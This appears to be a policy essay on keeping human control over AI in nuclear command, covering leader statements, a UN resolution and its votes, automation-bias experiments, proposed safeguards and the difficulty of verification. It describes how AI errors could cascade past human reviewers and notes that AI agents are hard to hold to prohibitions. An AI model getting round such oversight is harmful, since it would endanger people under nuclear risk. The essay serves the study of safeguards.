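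A channel for AI incidents could still be useful in a nuclear crisis. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company broke into a computer at a Chinese radar station by mistake. Chinese officers might take it for the start of an attack on their early-warning system. A quick call from Washington could give them a reason to wait, but only if they believed it. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel is a confidence-building measure. It helps people interpret what a machine has done but does not limit what either side may automate.

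Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

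The official Chinese account is much less specific. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The remark is about AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone and doesn't present it as an agreement between the two men. The agreement that Xinhua does report is to draw up an "action plan" for relations between the two countries.

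Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentions nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is a major military action, so Bessent's version would include it by implication, along with much conventional warfare that the Lima statement did not cover. But his wording is looser than that of the Lima statement, in which the leaders spoke of human *control* over a decision. Bessent spoke of decisions that a machine makes with humans "involved", which might mean only that somebody supervises.

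Bessent's exact words deserve little weight, because he is a finance minister who was answering questions on television, mostly about trade and computer chips, and the leaders may have used more careful words in their meeting. His remarks are weak evidence of a new commitment by China, because the Chinese account doesn't support them. They don't withdraw the Lima statement either. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

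### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico took the question to the United Nations. It began consultations in July 2025 and put forward a draft that October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft. Other powers have tested nuclear weapons on the territory of both Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

In the final text, the Assembly "demands" that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command them, whether or not those systems use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not already done so to publish policies saying that AI in command systems will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should also tell "relevant forums" how they are putting this into practice, though only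 voluntarily and without harming their national security. The Assembly also calls for work on common understandings and confidence-building measures, and it put the subject on the provisional agenda for its autumn 2026 session.

This is broader than the Lima statement because it covers the whole command system, from radar to silo. It is also vaguer about each part of that system, because it doesn't define "oversight". "Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly has, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so a state doesn't break international law by ignoring one.

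The draft went first to the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, from a disarmament group that follows these debates, names the eight opponents: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. (Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates this vote to 6 November, but France gave its explanation "after the vote" on 31 October, so the earlier date must be right.)

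The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. Yes votes came from 61% of the 193 member states, and 22 states did not vote at all.

Every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. China therefore abstained, and India's delegate said his country had too. If the analysis counts states outside the NPT, Pakistan must also have abstained, although it supports the principle.

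**What the joint texts say about nuclear weapons**

| Text | What it asks for | Nuclear-armed states that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, draft of February 2023 | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | The United States, which wrote it |
| Political Declaration, final version of November 2023 | Nothing | Includes the United States, United Kingdom and France |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | Includes the United States, United Kingdom, France and Pakistan |
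| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of the whole command system | None of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states |
| Trump–Xi understanding in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military actions, by the American account; nuclear weapons not named | United States; the Chinese account is more general |

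None of these texts deals with uncrewed platforms. The UN debate came closest on 3 November 2025, when the American delegate complained that Russia had tested its nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon while the committee was in session. The delegate called such weapons "novel and destabilizing" but did not mention that they have no crew.

### Why nuclear-armed states refused

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for the American, British and French governments, says they voted as they did because the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. It also repeats the promise from their 2022 joint paper, calling it a "long-standing commitment". The Trump administration thus endorsed that promise about six months before its own report to the NPT conference.

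Their complaint has some merit. The resolution mentions opportunities only for checking and carrying out nuclear disarmament. It leaves out the uses that nuclear-armed states care about, such as spotting a faulty sensor or giving a leader more time to decide.

Several other governments also thought the resolution said too little about AI's benefits, but they didn't vote against it. Australia wanted more about opportunities but voted yes because it thought the resolution sent "an important demand signal" about human control, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial automatic transcript. Switzerland also voted yes, while saying that the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities. The missing benefits can therefore explain a lack of enthusiasm,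 but they probably don't explain why three governments voted against a principle they were restating at the same time.

They may have disliked the precedent more than the content. Voting yes would have meant accepting that the General Assembly can make demands about how they run their nuclear command systems, and that they should report to outsiders on what they had done. A promise they wrote themselves carries no such expectation. This is a guess, but it fits their behaviour better than the reason they gave.

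The American refusal was partly about AI, whereas the French and British refusals seem to have been about nuclear weapons. At the same session, the Assembly passed a wider resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. The United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, voted against it with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare quotes the American explanation, a warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". France and the United Kingdom neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

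Russia's delegate told the committee on 30 October that separating AI in nuclear forces from the wider strategic balance was counterproductive. He said the subject was so sensitive that the states with nuclear weapons should be the main ones to discuss it. He also called the initiative premature, arguing that states had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, and that without one any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. He urged other delegations to vote no.

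The point about definitions is correct, and Su and colleagues had also made it. But it is a poor reason to reject this resolution, which asks states to develop common understandings as one of its main requests. The committee often votes on single paragraphs, so a government that wanted definitions could have supported that part and rejected others. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is easier to defend. Those states know how their own systems work, and they might speak more frankly without 180 other countries listening. But they would also control whether and when the subject came up.

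India agreed with parts of both arguments and abstained. Its delegate said humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons, and its foreign secretary said much the same in Geneva three months later. But India thought the concepts needed more discussion, that AI might improve nuclear command and control, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

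China's reasons are less clear. At the meeting on 30 October, its delegate spoke about a different resolution, a Japanese one on nuclear disarmament. He objected to making nuclear transparency a uniform standard and said each country should take transparency measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions. The same objection would apply to a request that nuclear-weapon states publish their policies and report on them. China had little reason to oppose the principle itself, which the resolution quoted from China's own statement with the United States.

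North Korea and Israel spoke at the same meeting about other resolutions. North Korea could hardly have voted yes, given its 2022 law on "automatic" retaliation, and Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

### What the refusals were worth

States disagree less than their votes suggest. Of the six nuclear-armed states that voted no in committee, three repeated the promise when explaining their votes, and a fourth made a version of it within six months.

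The resolution urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control and inform the relevant forums. The United States, France and Russia all voted against it. In the spring of 2026, all three described their policies in national reports to the NPT review conference, one of the most relevant forums. This was routine for the United States and France, but more notable for Russia, which had called such declarations premature in October 2025.

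The resolution may have had some influence on Russia, since it left Russia as the only one of the five that had said nothing. Or Russia may have wanted to look responsible at a conference where it expected criticism of its other nuclear policies. Either way, it chose its own wording and occasion. Each government writes its own national report without negotiating it with other states, so these reports added separate promises rather than a joint agreement.

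RSIS credits the resolution with creating a place for continued discussion of the human role in nuclear command. But *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes it as a cautious step that will be limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. When Switzerland voted yes, it pointed out that the text doesn't specify how the follow-up work should proceed, or what ensuring human control would involve for nuclear weapons in particular. The forum can produce papers and keep up some pressure, but it seems unlikely to produce an agreed definition of human control when the states that own the weapons have declined to endorse its agenda.

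### Does the promise make the weapons look acceptable?

Some non-nuclear states want human control but object for a different reason. They worry that a rule allowing only humans to decide to launch nuclear weapons could sound like permission for humans to launch them.

New Zealand made a similar point in the same debate about another resolution, which criticised "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric". Its delegate was uneasy because the phrase suggests that some nuclear rhetoric is responsible. Equatorial Guinea said more bluntly that no nuclear weapons are responsible or acceptable. The three Western powers have given this worry some support by titling the joint paper in which they promised human control *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*.

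The objection is also practical. Article VI of the NPT requires nuclear-weapon states to pursue negotiations on disarmament. A promise about human control requires almost nothing of them by comparison, and they could offer it as evidence that they take nuclear danger seriously while they build more weapons. Iran told the committee that risk reduction cannot replace genuine disarmament. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition on disarmament to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "elected to turn their back" anyway.

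Mexico and its co-sponsors answered mostly through the resolution's wording. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times in the two-page text, and the preamble states that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. Zimbabwe (2025) made the same point about its own vote, saying it supported the resolution "not as a license for any use or threat of use" but as a demand for human control until the weapons are eliminated.

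The more basic reply is that an accidental nuclear war would also harm countries that have never had nuclear weapons and never approved of them. Nobody expects the nine arsenals to disappear soon, so these countries have an interest in how nuclear states run them. A country that asks for human control is committed to the view that an automatic launch would be worse than a deliberate one, but it can still oppose both.

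Egypt, Iran, New Zealand and Zimbabwe evidently found this good enough, since all four voted yes. But the text they voted for was full of disarmament language, while the Lima sentence and the American account of Shenzhen have none. The objection will be harder to answer if future agreements come mainly from private meetings between leaders of nuclear-armed states.

There is little evidence so far that promises of human control have slowed disarmament. Zimbabwe complained that nuclear-armed states were enlarging and improving their arsenals, and New START has expired, but both developments have older and larger causes. China was building new missile silos years before Xi went to Lima, and Russia suspended New START in the same month that the first draft of the Political Declaration appeared.

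## Does a human decision at the end of the chain amount to control?

Suppose software sorts the warning data, classifies the data as an attack in progress and ranks the possible responses. A president then picks one and gives the order. A human has made the decision, so a state that promised only that humans would control the decision has kept its promise. But if the software was wrong and the president had no way to find out, it is hard to say that he controlled what happened.

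The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to people's reasons for acting. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. A nuclear launch would partly meet the tracing condition, since everyone would know who gave the order. The tracking condition is harder to meet. If a president would see the same screen and give the same order whether or not missiles were coming, his decision isn't responding to the facts.

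Even before modern AI, a president's decision could rest on a machine's error. No president has relied on reading the radar himself, and the computers behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 followed simple rules. Officers caught those errors because they could compare the displays with the sensors. Control therefore depends less on what the president personally knows than on whether someone in the chain can still discover a machine's error in time.

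### How an error reaches the president

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists the five functions of American nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces. The human control commitment, read narrowly, protects only the decision. The person making that decision can mistake an error from planning or monitoring for fact.

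The following example is invented. During a crisis, an image-recognition program built for conventional operations examines a satellite photograph and labels some trucks near a missile base as launch equipment, with 60% confidence. The label goes into a shared database without the confidence figure. Later a radar reports an ambiguous track. A second program, which combines sensor data with intelligence, finds the label in the database and raises its estimate that the track is a missile. A language model then writes a summary for the duty officer, who reads that several sources point to an attack. He looks for confirmation on another display, which draws on the same database. The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president, perhaps for 30 seconds, and gives a "high confidence" assessment that rests partly on the doubtful label.

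In this example, the doubt disappeared when one program passed its result to the next, and the sources agreed only because they shared an input. Both errors occurred without anyone ignoring evidence. Shanahan calls such errors cascading and warns that even minor ones could have disproportionate effects once several models feed into each other.

The program that misread the trucks isn't part of nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, by Shanahan's count, and far more conventional sensors and networks feed into such systems or could. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. Shanahan worries particularly about language models, because an analyst could use one for an ordinary assessment that later ends up in nuclear planning with no label showing that AI was used.

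Errors in planning take longer to reach the president. Months before a crisis, software might help planners choose targets and predict how an enemy would respond. If it underestimates the response, planners list an option that would start an all-out war as a "limited" strike, and that option then goes onto the one-page chart in the nuclear football. A president with six minutes can choose another option, but he can't redo the analysis. Software could also write options during the crisis. Daryl Kimball warned in a July 2026 speech, published by the Arms Control Association, that leaders might receive a menu of "adaptive targeting" countermoves devised by algorithms. If the menu leaves out waiting or telephoning the other side, a hurried leader may not think of doing either.

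Shanahan has since put more weight on these indirect routes. In September 2026, in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, he said that AI might do more harm by distorting what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions than by launching nuclear weapons on its own. He also spoke of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than ordinary overconfidence in machines. The phrase suggests people who rely on AI for so much of their picture of the world that they have no independent way to check it.

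Adding more reviewers may help less than it seems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software wrongly reports an attack once every ten years, and that three officers review each report, any of whom can stop it. If each officer independently catches nine errors in ten, a false report gets past all three about once in 10,000 years. If the officers trust the software too much and each catches only half, one gets through every 80 years. If they also read the same summary and so all miss the same errors, one gets through every 20 years.

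### The experiments on automation bias

Psychologists can measure how often people catch a machine's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's bad advice.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and made some of the automation fail. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures, although their instruments showed all of them. The researchers also sent a false message reporting an engine fire. Other indicators showed a healthy engine, but every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.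 An officer in a warning centre could make the same mistake and tell a superior in good faith that other evidence supported the alarm.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simpler simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the researchers had told them the other instruments were always correct.

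Nuclear forces have long relied on a second person to prevent mistakes, and Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person also reduces automation bias. They found that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow bad advice. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following bad advice) but not errors of omission (missing events). In another of their experiments, people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions.

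*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, studied automation bias in a national security setting by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also affected the results.

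A little knowledge of AI could therefore be worse than none, which is a concern for politicians and senior officers who have had a short briefing on it. Soldiers may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group better calibrated and less susceptible to automation bias. It attributes this to education and training, but selection could explain part of the difference, since the academy chooses whom it admits. The career officers and sergeants who would staff a warning centre may also behave differently from people at the academy.

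Training has not always worked that way. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004), the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

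There is less evidence on newer AI, and the best of it comes from medicine. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all of them had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. GPT-4o is now an old model. A better one would make fewer errors, but it could explain the remaining ones more persuasively.

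### From a simulator to a nuclear crisis

These experiments cannot show how often a president or a warning officer would accept a false report of a nuclear attack. The participants faced no real consequences, and most were not doing a job they had done for years. The researchers knew the right answer and made the machine fail often enough to measure the effect. In a nuclear crisis, nobody would know the answer in time, and the machine might have worked perfectly for a decade. The participants also saw the machine's output themselves, while a president would mostly hear about it from a general.

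The bias could be weaker in a real crisis. People often become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In the known false alarms, officers rejected their computers' warnings, and a president would have a very strong reason to hope the warning was wrong.

It could also be stronger, because stress and lack of time make checking harder. American officers in 1979 had good reason to be sceptical, because they dealt with harmless sensor readings almost every day. Software that removed nearly all the harmless alarms would also remove the daily practice of doubting them, and the few remaining errors would reach people who had rarely seen the system fail.

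The experiments show that even a trained person with access to the right instruments may not reliably use them. But the experiments can't provide the number a government would need to decide how far to trust its own procedures.

### What "human control" could cover

A state could apply human control to the final order, the options offered to the person giving it, the assessment of the attack, or the warning data used in that assessment. The table shows what each would mean.

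| What humans control | What it would require | What it would forbid | What software could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final order | A leader decides on every launch | Automatic triggers | Assess the attack and write every option |
| The options offered | Planners choose the targets and write the options, including waiting | AI-selected targets and AI-written menus of responses | Calculate flight times and look for mistakes in human plans |
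| The attack assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is under way and can give their reasons | Sending the leader a program's verdict as the official assessment | Detect and track objects, and offer an estimate for officers to question |
| The raw warning data | Some officers see sensor readings that AI has not filtered or merged | Designs in which officers can reach the sensors only through AI | Analyse a separate copy of the same data |

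The Biden–Xi statement covers only the final order. The broader American, British and French wording plausibly also covers the options and the assessment, because both are critical to informing a decision. No state has explicitly promised that its officers will continue to see unfiltered data.

That omission is serious because the assessment depends on the data. If the officers in 1979 had been able to see only the merged picture, a rule requiring humans to make the assessment would have had them simply repeat the computer's conclusion.

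Officers couldn't work from literally raw data, though, because an infrared satellite produces far too much for anyone to watch, and computers have processed radar signals for decades. A realistic rule would keep at least one display that uses simple, rule-based processing, so that engineers can trace any reading back to a sensor. That display would require money and staff. It would also sometimes show false tracks that the AI had correctly removed, and officers would have to decide which display to believe.

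Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security, makes "maintaining meaningful human control in nuclear decision-making processes" the first of five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The word "processes" covers more than the final order. Lin also wants governments to consider a country's whole nuclear posture when they judge the risks of AI. The same assessment software is more dangerous in a country that might launch within minutes than in the United Kingdom, whose submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire.

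### Where AI is entering nuclear command now

American officials describe AI's role in general terms. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to human authority, as Shanahan reports. Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, has since called AI integral to the command's mission. He specifically mentioned analysing and interpreting "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association.

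Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. This is compatible with Correll's statement, since Strategic Command does much of its planning and analysis outside the networks that carry warnings and orders. It is harder to reconcile with the Space Force's interest in using machine learning to sort missile tracks, a task very close to early warning. Some of the disagreement comes from how people define "nuclear command".

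Budgets are better evidence of where AI could be added than of where it is already used. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, asked for $71 billion for nuclear forces and their command systems in fiscal 2027, though that is not a figure for AI. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* describes the modernisation of nuclear command as replacing 1980s technology with digital systems, and it would be much easier to add AI to those later.

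A more revealing item is outside the nuclear budget. PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027* reports that the Pentagon wants more than $1.5 billion that year to expand access to the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command tool made by Palantir. The money is part of a request covering the combatant commands, the large headquarters that run American military operations. Strategic Command is one of them, so its staff could end up using the same tool as their colleagues in conventional warfare, which is the indirect route Shanahan describes.

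Conventional operations give some idea of the pressure to use such tools. Agahi notes that American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly shortened the process. She also cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. Human analysts can also rely on unverified intelligence, but faster targeting leaves less time to find the mistake.

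Other nuclear-armed states publish even less about their systems. Outsiders can't tell from their statements about human control how much of the warning given to a Russian or Chinese leader would come from machine learning.

### Safeguards beyond the final order

A feature in the November 2026 issue of Arms Control Today argues that governments need agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards (Arms Control Association, *AI and Nuclear Command*, 2026). The proposals of 2025 and 2026 would mostly give people better ways to discover errors, or keep AI out of places where people couldn't discover them.

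Kimball proposes that AI used in early warning stay physically disconnected from launch authority. An officer could still receive a program's warning of incoming missiles, but the program could not send anything to the launch system. He also wants automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block any step leading to nuclear use unless a human approved it. These measures would work well against an automatic launch, but a person misled by a false warning could still approve one.

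Independent sensors address that problem better, as long as their errors stay independent. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in the model could make both interpretations wrong at the same time. Separate software for each sensor, developed by different teams, would keep the errors more independent.

Shanahan calls for rigorous red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, before anyone relies on it. A warning centre could apply the same idea during an alert by giving one officer the job of arguing that the attack isn't real. The experiments with two-person crews suggest a second person is not enough. The dissenter would need different information, such as the simpler display, and the authority to speak to the president's advisers. Another AI model could also look for innocent explanations, but models trained on similar data may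 share the same blind spots.

All of these checks take minutes that launch on warning may not allow. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Doing so would probably improve human control more than any change to the software, because an officer who has an hour can telephone a radar station to check the warning. States that fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike would also find this the hardest proposal to accept.

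Horowitz points out that armed forces have strong reasons to train warning officers against automation bias. In one study he cites, by Bahner and colleagues (2008), 24 people ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though still not completely. Warning crews and the president's advisers could also practise with AI that is sometimes wrong.

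Shanahan also wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This is easy to do and would have helped the duty officer in the example of the trucks. But if almost every assessment eventually involves AI, disclosing that AI was used will no longer help anyone decide which assessments to check. It would be more useful for analysts to say what the AI did and which sources it used.

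**Limits by function.** Kimball would bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from changing targets during a nuclear war. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliatory launch highly risky and says states should avoid it. Shanahan would allow outright bans if a study showed that the combined effects were bad enough. He sees little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon security and scientific research. He is much more worried about AI agents, which can act across networks with little supervision, because it is harder to enforce prohibitions on an agent than to direct it towards a task.

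### What a fail-safe review would examine

A government can't choose sensible limits unless it knows where its forces use AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wants every nuclear-armed state to find out through fail-safe reviews. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which the group published in September 2026, describes these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

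The idea of such a review is older than modern AI. The Pentagon commissioned one at the end of the Cold War, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. A state can carry out a review without a rival's agreement and keep the results secret.

The group argues that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. Reviewers could check the first by feeding false data into the whole chain and recording what reaches the top. They could check the second by running exercises in which the AI is wrong and counting how often the staff notice. The third is difficult for AI that changes every few months, because a review may soon be out of date. Reviewers would need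 to look again after each major update.

Reviews would also need to cover much more than the nuclear forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information environment in their scope. It points out that the people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expert, and the AI specialists would need security clearances.

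The requirement that a review be independent may be the hardest to meet. A reviewer who can see everything usually works for the government or depends on its permission, and a government can ignore a secret report without embarrassment. A review can still find faults that the people running the systems would be glad to fix, but it is less likely to persuade a government to abandon a tool its commanders like.

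### The case against stricter control

People can misjudge too, for example when a tired officer overlooks a faulty sensor or advisers who expect an early launch push a president towards one. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that AI could help a president consider more careful choices in the few minutes available. For example, a good program might detect that an option would send missiles over a third country, or find a less destructive response that the planners had missed. A rule that only people may write options would prevent the program from proposing that less destructive response.

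The objection is strong against a complete ban but weaker against a rule that people must prepare the main options in advance and that AI may only criticise or add to them, with its contributions clearly labelled. Such a rule would keep most of the benefit, though a hurried president might still prefer the program's polished suggestion to the general's.

Strict limits on AI could also prevent better warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* suggests that AI could give leaders more time by processing satellite and radar data faster. Horowitz adds that people often expect too much of a technology at first, and that later it may work better than they believe, which he calls a trust gap. An officer who has learned to distrust AI might then dismiss a correct finding that an alarm was false. Safeguards written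 while people were overconfident could do harm if nobody revised them.

A state could use better software and still keep a separate display and a human assessment, so most of this benefit is compatible with the stricter forms of control. The main conflict is over time. If AI saves three minutes and human checks take four, the leader has less time than before. Whether the checks are worth the lost time depends on how often they find an error, which nobody has measured.

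Human control also doesn't stop a reckless leader from ordering a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, and that AI adds to the danger by encouraging arms races, miscalculation and faster wars among humans. Kimball, who supports the promise, notes that the world is already vulnerable to irrational behaviour by the few people who can order nuclear use. An American president with accurate warning, honest advisers and no AI could still order an unprovoked attack without breaking the commitment to human control.

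The remedy for that is to require a second person's consent. In 2018, the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that, when the United States is not already under attack, the defense secretary should certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first is valid, and the attorney general should certify that it is legal. This rule might also catch some AI errors if the officials did more than read the president's briefing.

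## Could anyone tell whether the promises were kept, and does it matter?

Outsiders have had one good chance to spot something close to an automatic launch system, the 1984 test of Perimeter. American intelligence tracked the test but did not at first see its significance. The public learned the system's purpose nine years later, from people who had worked on it.

### Why the first promise is so hard to inspect

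Inspectors could confirm that a rival was keeping the human control commitment only by showing that its nuclear forces contained no automatic trigger. If they examined 249 of the estimated 250 systems in American nuclear command, they still could not rule out a trigger in the last one.

Arms inspectors have usually had something to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer a neural network, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

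Launch software would be hard to inspect even if it contained no AI. Governments keep it secret, and inspectors who saw the code would have to trust that the same code was running in the bunkers and that nobody would replace it after they left. The general staff would presumably leave a system like Perimeter switched off during a peacetime visit. The consoles might also look identical whether the officers were free to refuse or had orders to turn their keys regardless. Whether the state was keeping its promise would then depend on the officers' orders, which no equipment can measure.

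Inspection could also make the inspected state less safe. If American inspectors learned which sensors Perimeter used, how strong a tremor would trigger them and how long the system waited after losing contact with Moscow, American planners would know a good deal about how to disable it in a first strike. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Better technology doesn't always help, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), because a tool that improves monitoring may also improve spying.

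*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the idea of a "zero-knowledge" review, which uses cryptography to prove that a program has a certain property without showing anyone the program. In principle, a state could prove that a piece of launch software never sends an order without an officer's key. But the proof would not show that the launch bunkers used that software, or that no other program could send the same order.

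An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, concludes that there is "no simple way to verify" promises of human control. A defector or an intercepted message might still reveal a breach, but no government can count on finding out in time.

### Is a missing crew easier to see?

A crew leaves more visible evidence than software does. Aircrews need a cockpit, an air supply and usually ejection seats, and a satellite photograph can show whether a parked aircraft has cockpit windows. Aircrews also need flight schools, simulators and a steady supply of recruits. A bomber that stayed in the air much longer than crewed bombers do would attract attention, as would a submarine that stayed at sea for a year without taking on food.

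Observers would also have to find out whether the vehicle carried nuclear weapons. Warheads need guarded storage and special handling, and signs of these are sometimes visible in commercial satellite images, as they were when Eveleth found a probable Burevestnik site. If a state let inspectors near a drone, they could check its weapons bay for neutrons, much as inspectors once checked Soviet missiles. They would learn little else about the aircraft, so a government might accept this more readily than a search of its launch software. The method would work less well on a warhead made only with uranium, which emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium.

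An aircraft that can fly with or without a crew would be much harder to check, because it has a cockpit and trained pilots either way. If the US Air Force ever flew an armed B-21 with nobody aboard, a satellite photograph would show the same bomber as before, so an observer would have to see whether anyone climbed in. Mobile missile launchers pose a similar problem, because engineers could add remote driving to a truck and leave the cab and seats in place.

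Vessels at sea are even harder to check. Observers who see sailors on deck as a submarine leaves port learn only that it had people aboard when it left. Satellites can photograph the Khabarovsk in harbour but could not show whether it had left a Poseidon on the seabed during its patrol.

Outsiders could probably detect a large fleet of purpose-built nuclear drones, which would take years to develop and test, but they would be much less likely to detect a few converted bombers or trucks.

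### The missiles aimed at the ocean

Governments have made an unverifiable promise about nuclear software before. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that their strategic missiles would have no targets by 30 May. The official text, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1994), presents this as a way to stop operating nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*, the United States removed the targeting data from three of its four types of strategic missile. The computers in the fourth type, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference, so the United States set those missiles to points in the ocean.

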